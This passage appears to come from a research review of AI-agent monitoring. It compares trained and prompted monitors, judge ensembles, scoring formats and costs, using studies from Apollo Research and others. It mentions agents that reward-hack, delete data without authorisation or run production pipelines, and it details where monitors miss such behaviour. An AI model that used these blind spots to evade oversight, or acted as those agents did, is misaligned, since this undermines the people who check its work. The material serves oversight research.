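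Their first monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a prompt based on OpenAI's earlier work, raised far too many false alarms. When it monitored Qwen3-14B, it missed misbehaviour in 2.3% of all cases, but its false alarm rate was 54.7%. Other monitors made similar mistakes. In one case, a model kept its own answer after reasoning that the metadata, which gave a different answer, might be wrong, but the monitor flagged it for relying on the metadata.

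Yang and colleagues responded with a stricter prompt that makes the monitor go through a checklist and return a report with a category of misbehaviour, its severity, exact quotes as evidence, a rationale and a confidence score. They collected 22,448 well-formed reports from GPT-4o-mini, which raised the most false alarms, and GPT-5-nano, which missed the most misbehaviour. They discarded any report whose quotes didn't match the original text exactly.

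They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, using supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 reports with the right verdict and DPO on 7,352 pairs, each with a right and a wrong report on the same trace. The two source monitors erred in opposite directions, so the new monitor could learn about both kinds of mistake from the pairs.

The labels are only partly reliable. Whether an answer moved to the cue can be determined without a model's judgment. But nobody checked the rationales, and a report could give the right verdict while citing a real but irrelevant quote. Yang and colleagues also count a report as a failure when the monitor doesn't flag a wrong answer. Since a wrong answer can be an honest mistake, training on that rule could teach a monitor to flag incompetence.

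### Did the training help?

Yang and colleagues give only a combined score for the trained monitors, with no separate figures for misses and false alarms. The score runs from 0 to 100. Averaged over their four sets of questions, it comes to:

| Cue | Prompt only | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's suggestion | 81.2 | 75.3 | 81.9 |
| Tick next to an answer | 85.3 | 78.1 | 85.5 |
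| Question repeated as an example with a wrong answer | 78.1 | 73.2 | 76.4 |
| Examples that all share one answer letter | 88.2 | 78.6 | 92.1 |
| Wrong answer already filled in | 90.0 | 80.6 | 89.3 |
| Metadata | 80.2 | 77.6 | 78.9 |
| Code that checks for an answer | 91.0 | 82.1 | 94.7 |
| Answer from unauthorised access | 82.7 | 84.2 | 68.6 |
| Average | 84.6 | 78.7 | 83.4 |

On these averages, the DPO monitor beats the same model without training on only four of the eight cues and is slightly worse overall, although the paper presents it as the best on six. Supervised fine-tuning made the score clearly worse.

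Even these differences say little about detection, because of how the paper defines the score:

missed share = (1 − share of all cases flagged) × share of answers that moved to the cue

false-alarm share = share of all cases flagged × share of answers that stayed the same

The combined score is the harmonic mean of one minus each of these two values. Both formulas use the monitor's overall flag rate, as if flags were independent of what the model had done, so a monitor that flags exactly the right quarter of cases gets the same score as one that flags a random quarter.

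Suppose 25% of answers move to the cue, 60% stay the same and the rest change to something else. A perfect monitor flags exactly that 25%. Under the formulas, it has a missed share of 18.75%, a false-alarm share of 15% and a combined score of 83. A monitor that never flags anything has a missed share of 25% and no false alarms, and scores 86.

This is close to the situation in the study. Between about 20% and 27% of answers moved to the cue, depending on the model, and at those rates a monitor that never raised a flag would score between 84 and 89. The DPO monitor's results suggest that it raises fewer flags than before. Its score rose on the code that checks for an answer, which rarely swayed Qwen3-4B, and fell sharply on unauthorised access, which swayed that model on 66% of the ethics questions. If so, DPO reduced false alarms, but the score doesn't show whether the monitor also got better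 at choosing what to flag. Counting flags separately among the answers that moved to the cue and those that didn't would show whether it did.

This study is weak evidence for training monitors, but the structured report may still be worth copying, since a reviewer can check an exact quote in seconds.

### A small trained monitor against large prompted ones

*ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better comparison, though on an easier kind of misbehaviour. Its monitor checks reasoning traces for harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon. It reads the user's request and the trace, but not the final answer. The paper excludes tool misuse and misaligned goals, so its results apply to agent monitoring only by analogy.

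The training set contains 7,000 traces from four open-weight models. Three larger models, including Qwen2.5-72B, analysed each trace step by step and voted on whether it was safe, potentially harmful or harmful. When all three disagreed, people decided the label. The roughly 4,000 traces on which all three agreed were used for supervised fine-tuning, with an analysis and verdict as the target. The other 3,000 or so were used for DPO pairs, each with a preferred analysis that reached the final label and a rejected one that didn't.

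Li and colleagues then trained Llama models with one billion and three billion parameters. The 2,200 test traces have labels from human experts, which avoids the circularity of Apollo's reference severities. Half of the eight models that produced the test traces also appear in the training data, and the other half are commercial models that don't. The results are F1 scores, in percent:

| Monitor | Prompt | Models seen in training | Commercial models |
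|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | from LlamaGuard-3 | 76.0 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | from ReasoningShield | 87.8 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | from LlamaGuard-3 | 80.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | from ReasoningShield | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| Trained Llama, 1B | from ReasoningShield | 89.4 | 77.7 |
| Trained Llama, 3B | from ReasoningShield | 91.8 | 81.4 |

Most of the trained monitor's 15.8-point lead over GPT-4o, reported in the paper's abstract, comes from a difference in prompts. For that figure, GPT-4o used a prompt written for a different moderation tool. With the trained monitor's prompt, GPT-4o is only 4 points behind on familiar models and about 1 point behind on commercial ones, where Qwen2.5-72B is slightly ahead of both.

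A 3B model that matches a 72B model is still impressive. It probably does so because Qwen2.5-72B helped write the training examples, so training transferred much of the large models' monitoring ability to the small one. The trained monitor is cheaper than the best prompted monitor but not much better. For a company on a fixed budget, the savings can be as valuable as better monitoring.

The explanations improved as well. People checked the analyses that three models wrote for the same 200 traces, 120 of them risky and 80 safe. The trained 3B monitor identified a passage that supported the verdict in 89% of the risky traces, compared with 54% for the same Llama model without training and 63% for the prompted Qwen2.5-32B. The untrained Llama model reported risks that weren't there in 44% of the safe traces, and the trained one did so in none. In *TRACE*, a benchmark unrelated to the reward-hacking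 dataset of the same name, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models built to detect unsafe content. They found that judging reasoning traces was substantially harder than judging prompts or answers, and that the models struggled to extract accurate evidence. Training on explanations may therefore help most with identifying accurate evidence, which an F1 score doesn't measure.

On the 1B model, supervised fine-tuning alone gave an F1 of 76.8, and adding DPO raised it to 86.3 with the same amount of data. This fits the idea that a monitor learns more about borderline cases when it is trained on paired right and wrong analyses.

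The 3B monitor raised a false alarm on about 10% of the safe traces, which would be a problem inside an AI company. Many of the test questions concern dangerous subjects, so ordinary coding work would presumably produce fewer false alarms. But the paper has no results at a false alarm rate of 1%, which is roughly the rate of Anthropic's internal monitors.

### Why the Kimi pilot found no gain

The most important difference is probably the strength of the baseline. Before training, Llama-3.2-1B had an F1 of 4.2, which suggests it could barely do the task. Almost any training method produces a very large gain in such a model. Kimi K2.6 was already a capable monitor, especially with a good prompt.

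Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. The F1 score rose from 80.1 for the 0.5B model to 87.3 for the 3B and 90.1 for the 72B. Since the 72B model had already scored 89.0 and 82.5 on the two groups of traces with a prompt alone, training can't have added nearly as much to it as to the small models. For a company deciding whether to fine-tune a strong monitor, that smaller gain is more relevant than the gains of a 1B model.

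The training targets differed too. The Kimi monitor learned only the two extreme scores, while the monitors trained on explanations also learned what to point to. Li and colleagues used three levels of harm, so their monitor could at least learn that some bad cases are worse than others. Neither paper trained the same model on the same trajectories with and without explanations, so their results don't establish how much the explanations matter.

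The studies also differ in how similar the training and test data were. The Kimi monitor was trained on invented trajectories and tested on real ones, from environments that were not in its training data. Yang and colleagues set aside a random 20% of their data for testing, so the training and test data had the same cues, kinds of questions and monitored model. These are the most favourable conditions for a trained monitor, but the gains were still hard to detect. The similarity in Li and colleagues' study was somewhere in between.

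The results suggest that this similarity matters a great deal. GuardReasoner, another family of small monitors, was also trained on explanations and then with DPO on hard cases, but its examples were prompts and answers instead of reasoning traces. Its 3B version scored 80.0 on the reasoning traces, while the ReasoningShield monitor of the same size scored 89.6. Explanations seem to be of limited use when they are about a different kind of text from the one being monitored.

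One could separate these causes by training Kimi K2.6 on the same synthetic trajectories, with checked explanations as targets, and comparing it with the selected prompt on the same real trajectories. If the trained model still did no better than the prompt, the training targets would be an unlikely cause.

### How many trajectories pay for the training

If training mainly makes a monitor cheaper, the decision depends on volume:

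break-even number of trajectories = cost of training ÷ saving per trajectory

The cost of training should include labelling, failed training runs and testing. Suppose these total $5,000, and that a small trained monitor costs 2 cents per trajectory where a prompted frontier model costs 17 cents. The company saves 15 cents per trajectory and breaks even after about 33,000 trajectories, which takes a little over three weeks at 10,000 trajectories a week and well over a year at 500.

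The saving has to be measured against the cheapest prompted monitor that detects as much. If a mid-sized model with a good prompt matches that detection for 3 cents, the saving is only 1 cent and the break-even point moves to 500,000 trajectories. In the example with 17 cents, a company that never tried the cheaper model would overestimate the return on its investment.

False alarms can also use up the saving. If reviewing a flag takes ten minutes and a reviewer costs $60 an hour, each false alarm costs $10, so one extra false alarm per hundred trajectories adds 10 cents per trajectory. That would leave 5 cents of the 15-cent saving and triple the break-even point to 100,000 trajectories. This assumes that people read every flag. Where they read only a small sample, as at Anthropic, extra false alarms take the place of real cases in that sample, and reviewers miss more misbehaviour.

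In Li and colleagues' tests, the trained 3B monitor took 5.8 seconds per trace and used 6 GB of graphics memory, while Qwen2.5-72B took 55 seconds and used 135 GB, which requires at least two 80 GB graphics processors. If each processor costs $2 an hour, reading a trace costs about 0.3 cents with the small monitor and 6.1 cents with the large one. At those rates, the small monitor would save enough to cover $5,000 in training costs after about 86,000 traces. The tests didn't use the faster serving software that Li and colleagues recommend, so in practice both monitors would cost less to run, and the break-even point would probably be higher.

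### When the agents change

The calculation assumes that the trained monitor stays as good as it was when it was tested. The clearest evidence against this is the drop between the last two columns of the ReasoningShield results. On traces from commercial models that weren't in the training data, the trained 3B monitor lost 10.4 points, while GPT-4o lost 7.6 with the same prompt and Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.5. Some of these traces must be harder, since every monitor did worse on them, but the trained monitor lost the most.

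The gap widens when the questions are unfamiliar as well. On commercial models' traces with questions from BeaverTails, which is not in the training data, the trained monitor scored 64.6 and the prompted Qwen2.5-72B scored 75.4. With questions from AIR-Bench, which is in the training data, the trained monitor led by 86.7 to 83.3. The paper describes its monitor as generalising robustly, which is true compared with older moderation tools, but compared with a large prompted model it does best on data that resembles its training data.

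AI companies replace their agents every few months, and a new agent may write very different traces. A company should therefore keep a labelled set of trajectories from each new agent and run both the trained monitor and a prompted one on it. If the trained monitor does worse, the company can retrain it on its recent mistakes. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), which detects unsafe reasoning in models that also process images, includes a similar step. After a first round of DPO, the researchers collected cases their monitor misjudged, used its wrong outputs as the rejected responses in new preference pairs, and ran DPO again.

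Each time the company retrains its monitor, it has to recover the cost before the next agent arrives. If retraining costs $3,000 and the monitor still saves 15 cents per trajectory, that takes 20,000 trajectories. The company also has to check a prompted monitor on the new agent, but adapting it may only require editing the prompt, and moving it to a better model requires no training. A company that fine-tuned GPT-4o in 2025 would now have to check whether its monitor still beats a current model with a page of instructions.

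Retraining the monitor can't make up for some changes in the agent. After Yan and Hewitt trained agents on flawed rewards, even the stronger of their two monitors missed most of the hacks, because the traces often no longer contained evidence of them. On the task where models favoured answers from Gemini, the stronger monitor caught no more hacks than the weaker one. If a trained monitor's detection rate falls after an agent update, it is worth having a person read a few of the missed traces before paying for new labels. If that person can't find the evidence either, the money is better spent on showing the monitor more of what the agent did.

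## Averaging several judges: Apollo's comparison of sixteen models

A company that doesn't want to retrain a monitor for every new agent can have several existing models score each trajectory and average the scores. Averaging helps only if the models make different mistakes. In July 2026, Apollo Research had 16 models score the same 2,904 trajectories on a scale from 1 to 10. Six of the models are from Anthropic's Claude family, six from Google's Gemini family and four from OpenAI's GPT family.

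Each judge read the full trajectory. The inserted failures and model-made reference scores are the same kind as in Apollo's prompt study. Again, Apollo doesn't say whether the judges saw the agents' reasoning traces. Unless stated otherwise, the judges in the results below had native thinking set to high.

### Judges that see the same thing and score it differently

Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the trajectories best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the reference. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.89 even with native thinking off. GPT-5.5 ranked the trajectories slightly less well than Opus 4.8 but had about the same mean absolute error. At the low end, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.67 with thinking off.

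These totals don't show how much a single judge's performance varied between kinds of failure. Its correlation could differ by up to 0.15, and its mean absolute error by up to 0.9. Most judges did best on unauthorised deletions and worst on ignored instructions. Only 45 trajectories had a reference score of 10, so the study provides little evidence about how well judges recognise the most catastrophic cases.

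Judges with similar rankings can also use the scale very differently. In one of Apollo's examples, an agent commits a website token to a configuration file. The agent notes, correctly, that tokens of this type are visible to the public by design. The reference score is 2, because committing real values to version control is a minor bad practice. Eight judges scored it as follows:

| Judge | Score |
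|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 8 |

The GPT judges' outputs described the token as giving little access but still rated its exposure as serious. A company that reviews everything scored 7 or higher would get a false alarm from GPT-5.5 but not from Opus 4.8.

Apollo found similar patterns across the dataset. Claude models often identify a violation and then discount it, especially when the work looks local or internal. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 discount the least. Gemini 3.1 Pro tends to excuse behaviour that nobody explicitly prohibited, such as skipping human confirmation before a destructive database migration. Gemini 2.5 Flash often scores violations as production incidents whatever the context. *AutoMonitor-Bench* also found that most monitors trade misses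 against false alarms, as one would expect if monitors differ partly in how readily they flag.

### Why averaging helps, and where it stops helping

Define a judge's error on a trajectory as its score minus the reference score. Suppose that *k* judges have errors with the same variance *s*², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. The sum of the errors then has variance *ks*² + *k*(*k* − 1)*rs*², where the second term comes from the pairs. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average:

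variance of the mean error = *s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *k*)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) proves this for judges that return verdicts, and *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) derives it for judges that return scores. Adding judges shrinks the second part of the formula but leaves the first part, *r*, unchanged.

The highest error correlation that Apollo found between two Claude models was 0.78. The table compares this with an illustrative correlation of 0.3:

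| Judges averaged | Variance left if *r* = 0.78 | Variance left if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 89% | 65% |
| 3 | 85% | 53% |
| 5 | 82% | 44% |
| No limit | 78% | 30% |

The typical size of an error is the square root of its variance, so it falls more slowly than the variance does. Averaging three judges reduces it by about 8% in the first case and 27% in the second. Acharya and colleagues conclude that at correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, most of the benefit comes from adding the second or third judge.

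The formula assumes that the judges are equally good. If the second judge's typical error is *q* times the first's, a plain average of the two has a lower variance than the first judge alone only when:

*q*² + 2*rq* < 3

At a correlation of 0.3, the second judge's typical error can be up to 46% larger than the first's before averaging the two is worse than using the first alone. At 0.78, the limit is only 12%. A company that adds a cheap judge to a very good one can therefore get a worse monitor, unless it gives the cheap judge less weight.

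Variance also doesn't measure constant bias. Two judges' biases roughly cancel if one scores a point too high on average and the other a point too low, but if both score a point too low, their average is also a point too low. This is a limitation for the strongest judges, because even GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which generally gave higher scores than the others, were at or below the reference on average.

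The trio with the lowest mean absolute error was GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Apollo recommends against using Gemini 2.5 Pro as a single judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes over-scores because it gives more weight to downstream consequences, and this may have lowered the trio's error by offsetting the other two judges' caution.

A company can deal with a constant bias without paying for an ensemble, though. It can measure the bias on labelled trajectories and subtract it, or set the threshold from the judge's scores on harmless runs. One judge can therefore provide some of the ensemble's improvement in mean absolute error. A judge's tendency to misread particular kinds of trajectory is much harder to subtract, so adding a second judge helps more with those errors.

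### Running one judge again or adding another

Each score's error combines the judge's constant bias, a further error it repeats on that particular trajectory, and random variation between runs. Averaging repeated runs of the same judge reduces only the random part, dividing its variance by the number of runs.

Apollo found that resampling the same model barely reduced the mean absolute error for most models. It helped small models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini the most, while Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 gained little because their scores hardly change between runs. Even for small models, a second call to a different model was almost always better than a second call to the same one. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* likewise reports that diverse ensembles outperform ensembles of identical monitors on coding tasks.

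In the variance formula, two runs of the same judge behave like two judges whose errors have a high correlation *c*. If the judges are equally good, adding a different model is better than running the same one again whenever *r* is lower than *c*, which will nearly always be true.

But Apollo compares equal numbers of calls, and repeating a call to one model can be much cheaper than calling a new one. Providers can cache a trajectory after the first reading and charge less to read it again, whereas a second provider charges the full price. In the earlier example, a reading costs 2 cents for input and 0.25 cents for output. If cached input costs a tenth as much, five runs of one judge cost 4.05 cents, while single runs of two equally expensive judges cost 4.5 cents.

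Whether about 4 cents is better spent on a second judge or on five runs of the same one depends on how noisy the judge is. If two different judges have an error correlation of 0.4, averaging them leaves 70% of the variance. Five runs of a stable judge with *c* = 0.9 leave 92%, so the second judge is clearly better. Five runs of a very noisy one with *c* = 0.5 leave 60%, so resampling is better. Apollo suggests repeated calls with caching for small models, possibly as part of a larger ensemble, but it got its best results from different models.

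### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

Apollo found error correlations of up to 0.78 within the Claude family and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern. The best pairs and trios all combined models from different providers.

Apollo also reports that the rankings by Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 had a correlation of 0.93, higher than any judge's correlation with the reference. Two perfect judges would also agree with each other, so agreement alone doesn't make a judge redundant. But when two judges agree with each other more than with the reference, they probably share some errors, or both detect something the reference misses. If the reference is wrong about a trajectory, every judge that scores it correctly appears to make the same mistake, which may account for some of the measured error correlation.

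Hossain and colleagues are less optimistic about mixing providers. Their judges chose the better of two answers, which is a different task from monitoring, but the models include newer ones than Apollo's. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56. To see what this means for a panel, one can convert it into an equivalent number of independent judges:

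effective number of judges = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For these three models, the result is about 1.4. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models, so choosing models from different companies did not make their errors more independent on this task.

The two studies conflict less than they first seem to, because the only single-provider panel of frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested was made up of Gemini models, the one family in which Apollo found no shared pattern. Their result therefore leaves open whether three Claude models would be as good as a mixed trio. But they did find that judges from three companies can share more than half of their error variance, so a builder should measure the correlation instead of inferring it from the providers' names.

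Small open-weight models were much more independent of the frontier models, with an average correlation of 0.07, but they were also much less accurate, which limited the benefit of their independence. On one dataset, a majority vote of six frontier and five open-weight judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an even smaller benefit. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were compared with the majority opinion of 100 people. By the formula above, the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, and five of them would have been worth 1.96. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

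The combined vote of Kohli's nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Apollo reports that ensembles outperformed every individual model. The results probably differ partly because Kohli gave every judge's vote equal weight, while Apollo's best ensembles contained only selected models. Apollo also averaged ten-point scores, which keep more information than votes. Apollo's result is more relevant to monitoring, but Kohli's is a good reason to compare any ensemble with its best member rather than its average member.

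### What the better ranking costs

These are the prices per grade, meaning per trajectory scored, of the judges and ensembles that Apollo recommends:

| Judge or ensemble | Native thinking | Price per grade | Price for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | high | $0.04 | $4,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash + GPT-5.4 Nano | both high | $0.044 | $4,400 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | off | $0.19 | $19,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash + GPT-5.4 + Claude Sonnet 5 | high, off, off | $0.34 | $34,000 |
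| Claude Opus 4.8 | high | $0.42 | $42,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro + GPT-5.5 + Claude Opus 4.8 | all high | $0.89 | $89,000 |

The cheap pair, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano, is the easiest to justify. It costs 0.4 cents per trajectory, a tenth more than Gemini 3 Flash alone, so even a small improvement is worth the price. Apollo reports that averaging two cheap models often beats a single run of an expensive one. But GPT-5.4 Nano is a poor judge by itself and tends to base its scores on the worst possible harm, so a company should check the pair on its own trajectories.

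Among the strongest judges, averaging brings small gains at a high price. Opus 4.8 alone had a Spearman correlation of 0.90. Adding GPT-5.5 raised it to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro as well raised it to 0.92, at more than twice the price of Opus 4.8 alone. Mean absolute error fell from roughly 0.9 for the best single judges to 0.85 for the best pair and 0.82 for the best trio.

Even these gains are probably too high. Sixteen models make 120 pairs and 560 trios, and Apollo chose the best ones using the same trajectories on which it reports their results. It therefore calls the figures an upper bound. With almost 3,000 trajectories, chance typically shifts a correlation of 0.90 by only about 0.004, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Choosing the ensemble on half of the trajectories and testing it on the other half would show how much of the gain remains.

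It is also unclear how a gain of 0.02 would affect detection, because this study, like Apollo's prompt study, reports no true positive rates at a low false positive rate.

The expensive trio is unlikely to pay for itself by saving reviewers' time. It costs 47 cents more per trajectory than Opus 4.8. If a company flags 1% of trajectories and each review costs $10, it spends an average of 10 cents per trajectory on review, so even eliminating every false alarm would save less than the trio adds. To justify its price, the trio has to catch more misbehaviour. If 1 in 1,000 trajectories is bad and the trio catches five percentage points more of them, each additional bad trajectory caught costs $9,400. That is a low price for catching an attempt to sabotage a training run, but far too much for finding a carelessly committed test key.

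A two-stage monitor would reduce this cost. In its May 2026 agenda, Apollo Research describes running a fast, general monitor first, then a stronger or more specialised one on whatever the first flags. If the cheap pair scored everything and the expensive trio rescored the top 5%, the cost would be about 9 cents per trajectory. The trio couldn't recover anything the cheap pair ranked below the top 5%, so high recall matters more in the first stage than exact scores.

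Longer explanations are not worth paying for in themselves. The first version of Apollo Research's July study reports that the judges' average explanation length ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 characters and had almost no correlation with their accuracy.

### Mean, majority or any flag

Apollo averages the judges' scores. A company could instead let each judge decide whether to flag the trajectory and then combine the decisions. If it flags a trajectory whenever any judge does, and each of *k* independent judges has a false positive rate of *f*, then all of them have to stay silent for a harmless trajectory to escape:

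false positive rate of "flag if any flags" = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

The same reasoning works for true positives. For three independent judges, each with a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%, the rules give:

| Rule | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any judge flags | 99.7% | 14.3% |
| At least two flag | 93.9% | 0.7% |
| All three flag | 61.4% | 0.01% |

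A majority vote does very well here because the judges are independent. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, every rule would give 85% and 5%. Real judges fall between these two cases, and the correlations above suggest that a vote will help much less than the table implies.

The "flag if any flags" rule detects more but also raises more false alarms. To hold the combined false positive rate at 1%, each of three independent judges could have a rate of only 0.33%, so each would need a stricter threshold and would catch less. The rule makes most sense when each judge looks for a different kind of failure, because then the others may have little reason to flag what one judge detects.

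When all the judges use the same scale, these rules are easier to compare as ways of combining three scores. "Flag if any flags" applies the threshold to the highest score, and a majority vote applies it to the middle one. Apollo's two examples of disagreement, one of which is the website token, show the difference. In the other, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, changing production data in ways that are hard to reverse.

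| | Production pipeline | Website token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Mean | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Middle score | 6 | 3 |
| Highest score | 7 | 7 |
| Reference | 8 | 2 |

With a threshold of 7, the mean and the middle score miss the production incident, while the highest score flags both cases. At 6, the mean and the middle score separate the two cases correctly. No threshold on the highest score can do so, because that score depends entirely on GPT-5.5. Two examples chosen to show disagreement can't establish which rule is best, but they show why an ensemble needs its own threshold, since one carried over from a single judge may be too high or too low.

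The mean is also vulnerable to failed judges, because one extreme enough score can shift it by any amount, however many judges are averaged. Acharya and colleagues point out that judges sometimes fail completely, for example by returning output that the software can't read and records as zero. In their data this happened in about 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, where the smallest model failed on a third of the multilingual samples. If two judges score a trajectory 9 and 8 and a third fails with a 0, the mean is 5.7 and the median is 8.

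Acharya and colleagues therefore recommend the geometric median, which is the ordinary median when each judge returns one score. They find that the mean is better when errors are ordinary noise. For a monitor, a sensible compromise is to rerun or drop any judge whose output is unreadable and average the rest. With only two judges, the median equals the mean and so offers no protection.

A majority vote also fails when related judges form the majority. In a panel of Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, the two Claude models would usually agree and outvote GPT-5.5. Hossain and colleagues found this problem in their panel of ten open-weight judges. In 104 of the 319 cases where the majority was wrong, removing one cluster of judges with correlated errors made the majority verdict correct.

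More elaborate voting rules haven't solved this. Hossain and colleagues tested one rule that discounts agreement between judges with correlated errors and another that counts only support from outside a suspect cluster. Neither consistently beat a plain majority. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy, as well as a standard statistical method for estimating each judge's error rates. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Effort seems better spent on choosing the judges than on combining their votes.

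### Debate and agentic monitors

Judges can also debate a trajectory instead of scoring it separately. One argues that the severity is low, another argues that it is high, and a third decides. An agentic monitor investigates a trajectory in several steps, for instance by looking up similar cases or running the agent's code. Both methods seem well suited to cases like the website token, where the judges agree on the facts but disagree about their importance.

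In May 2026, Apollo Research wrote that neither approach had beaten simple ensembles, while ensembles and fine-tuning had both produced clear improvements. Apollo gives no figures, so readers can't tell how close the comparison was, which ensembles it used or whether the methods used equal compute. A debate needs at least three calls, about as many as a three-judge ensemble, so if the two tied at equal compute, the main reason to prefer the ensemble would be its simplicity.

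The negative result on debate may be even weaker. Apollo gives some research questions to AI agents, along with a broad task description and a dataset, and one of its examples is whether debate beats a single monitor. It counts the agents' successes as evidence but considers their failures uninformative, because the agent may have been too weak to build a good debate. Apollo doesn't say whether its statement about debate relies on such experiments.

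## Yes/no, ten-point and hundred-point scores

Asking a judge for a score from 1 to 10 instead of a yes or no adds almost nothing to the price of monitoring, since either answer is only a token or two long. Adding a second judge can double the price. Storf and colleagues measured a very large gain in detection from using scores, although much of it may depend on how readily their monitor answered yes.

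### One verdict, five verdicts or a score

Storf and colleagues compared four formats with three monitor models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The monitors read synthetic trajectories from STRIDE and Gloom, without the agents' reasoning traces. This test did not include the real environments of ControlArena. In every format, the added instructions told the monitor to write its analysis first. They then told it to answer with only YES or NO, only a number from 1 to 10, or only a number from 1 to 100. The fourth format was the average of five separate yes/no answers. (The paper says that chain-of-thought was suppressed for this test, which presumably means that native thinking was off, since the instructions still ask for a written analysis.)

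The exact figures they give are for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Format | Model calls | Partial AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 1 | 0.269 |
| Mean of five yes/no answers | 5 | 0.495 |
| One score from 1 to 10 | 1 | 0.905 |

Guessing would score 0.1, so a single verdict was not far above chance on this measure. The 1-to-100 scale did about as well as the 1-to-10 scale. Storf and colleagues chose the shorter scale because models tend to use a hundred-point scale inconsistently and answer in multiples of 5. They describe the setting behind these figures only as the base configuration, so it is unclear which prompt they used and whether the trajectories came from STRIDE, Gloom or both.

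The middle row shows that Gemini did not always give the same verdict on the same trajectory. If its five answers had always agreed, their average would have separated the trajectories exactly as well as one answer. Averaging helps because three yes answers out of five presumably indicate less confidence than five out of five. But five answers measure confidence only crudely, since the share of yes answers has a standard error of 0.22 when the probability of a yes is one half. METR's yes/no votes on MALT were similarly disappointing.

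### How much depends on where the monitor draws the line

A yes/no verdict gives only one point on the ROC curve besides the two corners, where a monitor flags nothing or everything. If the monitor flags a share *t* of bad trajectories and a share *f* of harmless ones, the curve runs in a straight line from the origin to (*f*, *t*). The height of that line at a false positive rate of *x* is *tx* ÷ *f*.

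Partial AUROC is the average height between 0 and 0.20. If *f* is above 0.20, the whole stretch lies on that straight line, so the average is just the height at the midpoint, 0.10:

partial AUROC = 0.1 × *t* ÷ *f*

With *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.35, this gives 0.27, Gemini's score. No yes/no monitor with a false positive rate above 20% can reach 0.5, even if it catches every bad trajectory.

If *f* is 0.20 or less, the curve bends inside the stretch. It rises to (*f*, *t*) and then continues more gently towards the top right corner. At a false positive rate of 0.20, its height is:

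*u* = *t* + (1 − *t*) × (0.20 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

The partial AUROC is the area under both pieces, divided by 0.20:

partial AUROC = [*ft* ÷ 2 + (0.20 − *f*) × (*t* + *u*) ÷ 2] ÷ 0.20

A stricter monitor that still outputs only yes or no would score 0.75 by this formula if *t* = 0.85 and *f* = 0.05.

The two monitors could even be the same model with different instructions. Here is an invented monitor that could draw its line in any of four places:

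| The monitor says yes if it is | Bad trajectories flagged | Harmless trajectories flagged | Partial AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 20% | 1% | 0.27 |
| fairly confident | 85% | 5% | 0.75 |
| suspicious | 92% | 20% | 0.46 |
| slightly uneasy | 95% | 35% | 0.27 |

If the monitor returned a graded score that allowed all four thresholds, its partial AUROC would be 0.77. A single yes/no verdict achieves almost all of that if its threshold is well placed, but only about a third if it is badly placed.

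Storf and colleagues don't report how often Gemini answered yes, so its 0.269 could come from flagging far too much or far too little. The added instructions didn't say how sure it had to be to answer yes. If its results were like the bottom row, a stricter instruction could have closed most of the gap to the ten-point score. The test is good evidence that a score is safer than a yes/no verdict with an untested threshold, but it doesn't show that verdicts are inherently this bad.

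A company that can't review every yes has to pick some at random, because the verdicts don't show which are worse. The straight line shows what share of the bad trajectories it then catches. If it can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1%, it can review one in 35 of the flags from the monitor in the bottom row, and it catches 2.7% of the bad trajectories. It catches 17% with the monitor in the second row and 20% with the one in the top row. A company with so little review capacity would do better with the top-row monitor than the second-row one, although the top-row monitor's partial AUROC is much lower.

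### What a different scale does to the scores

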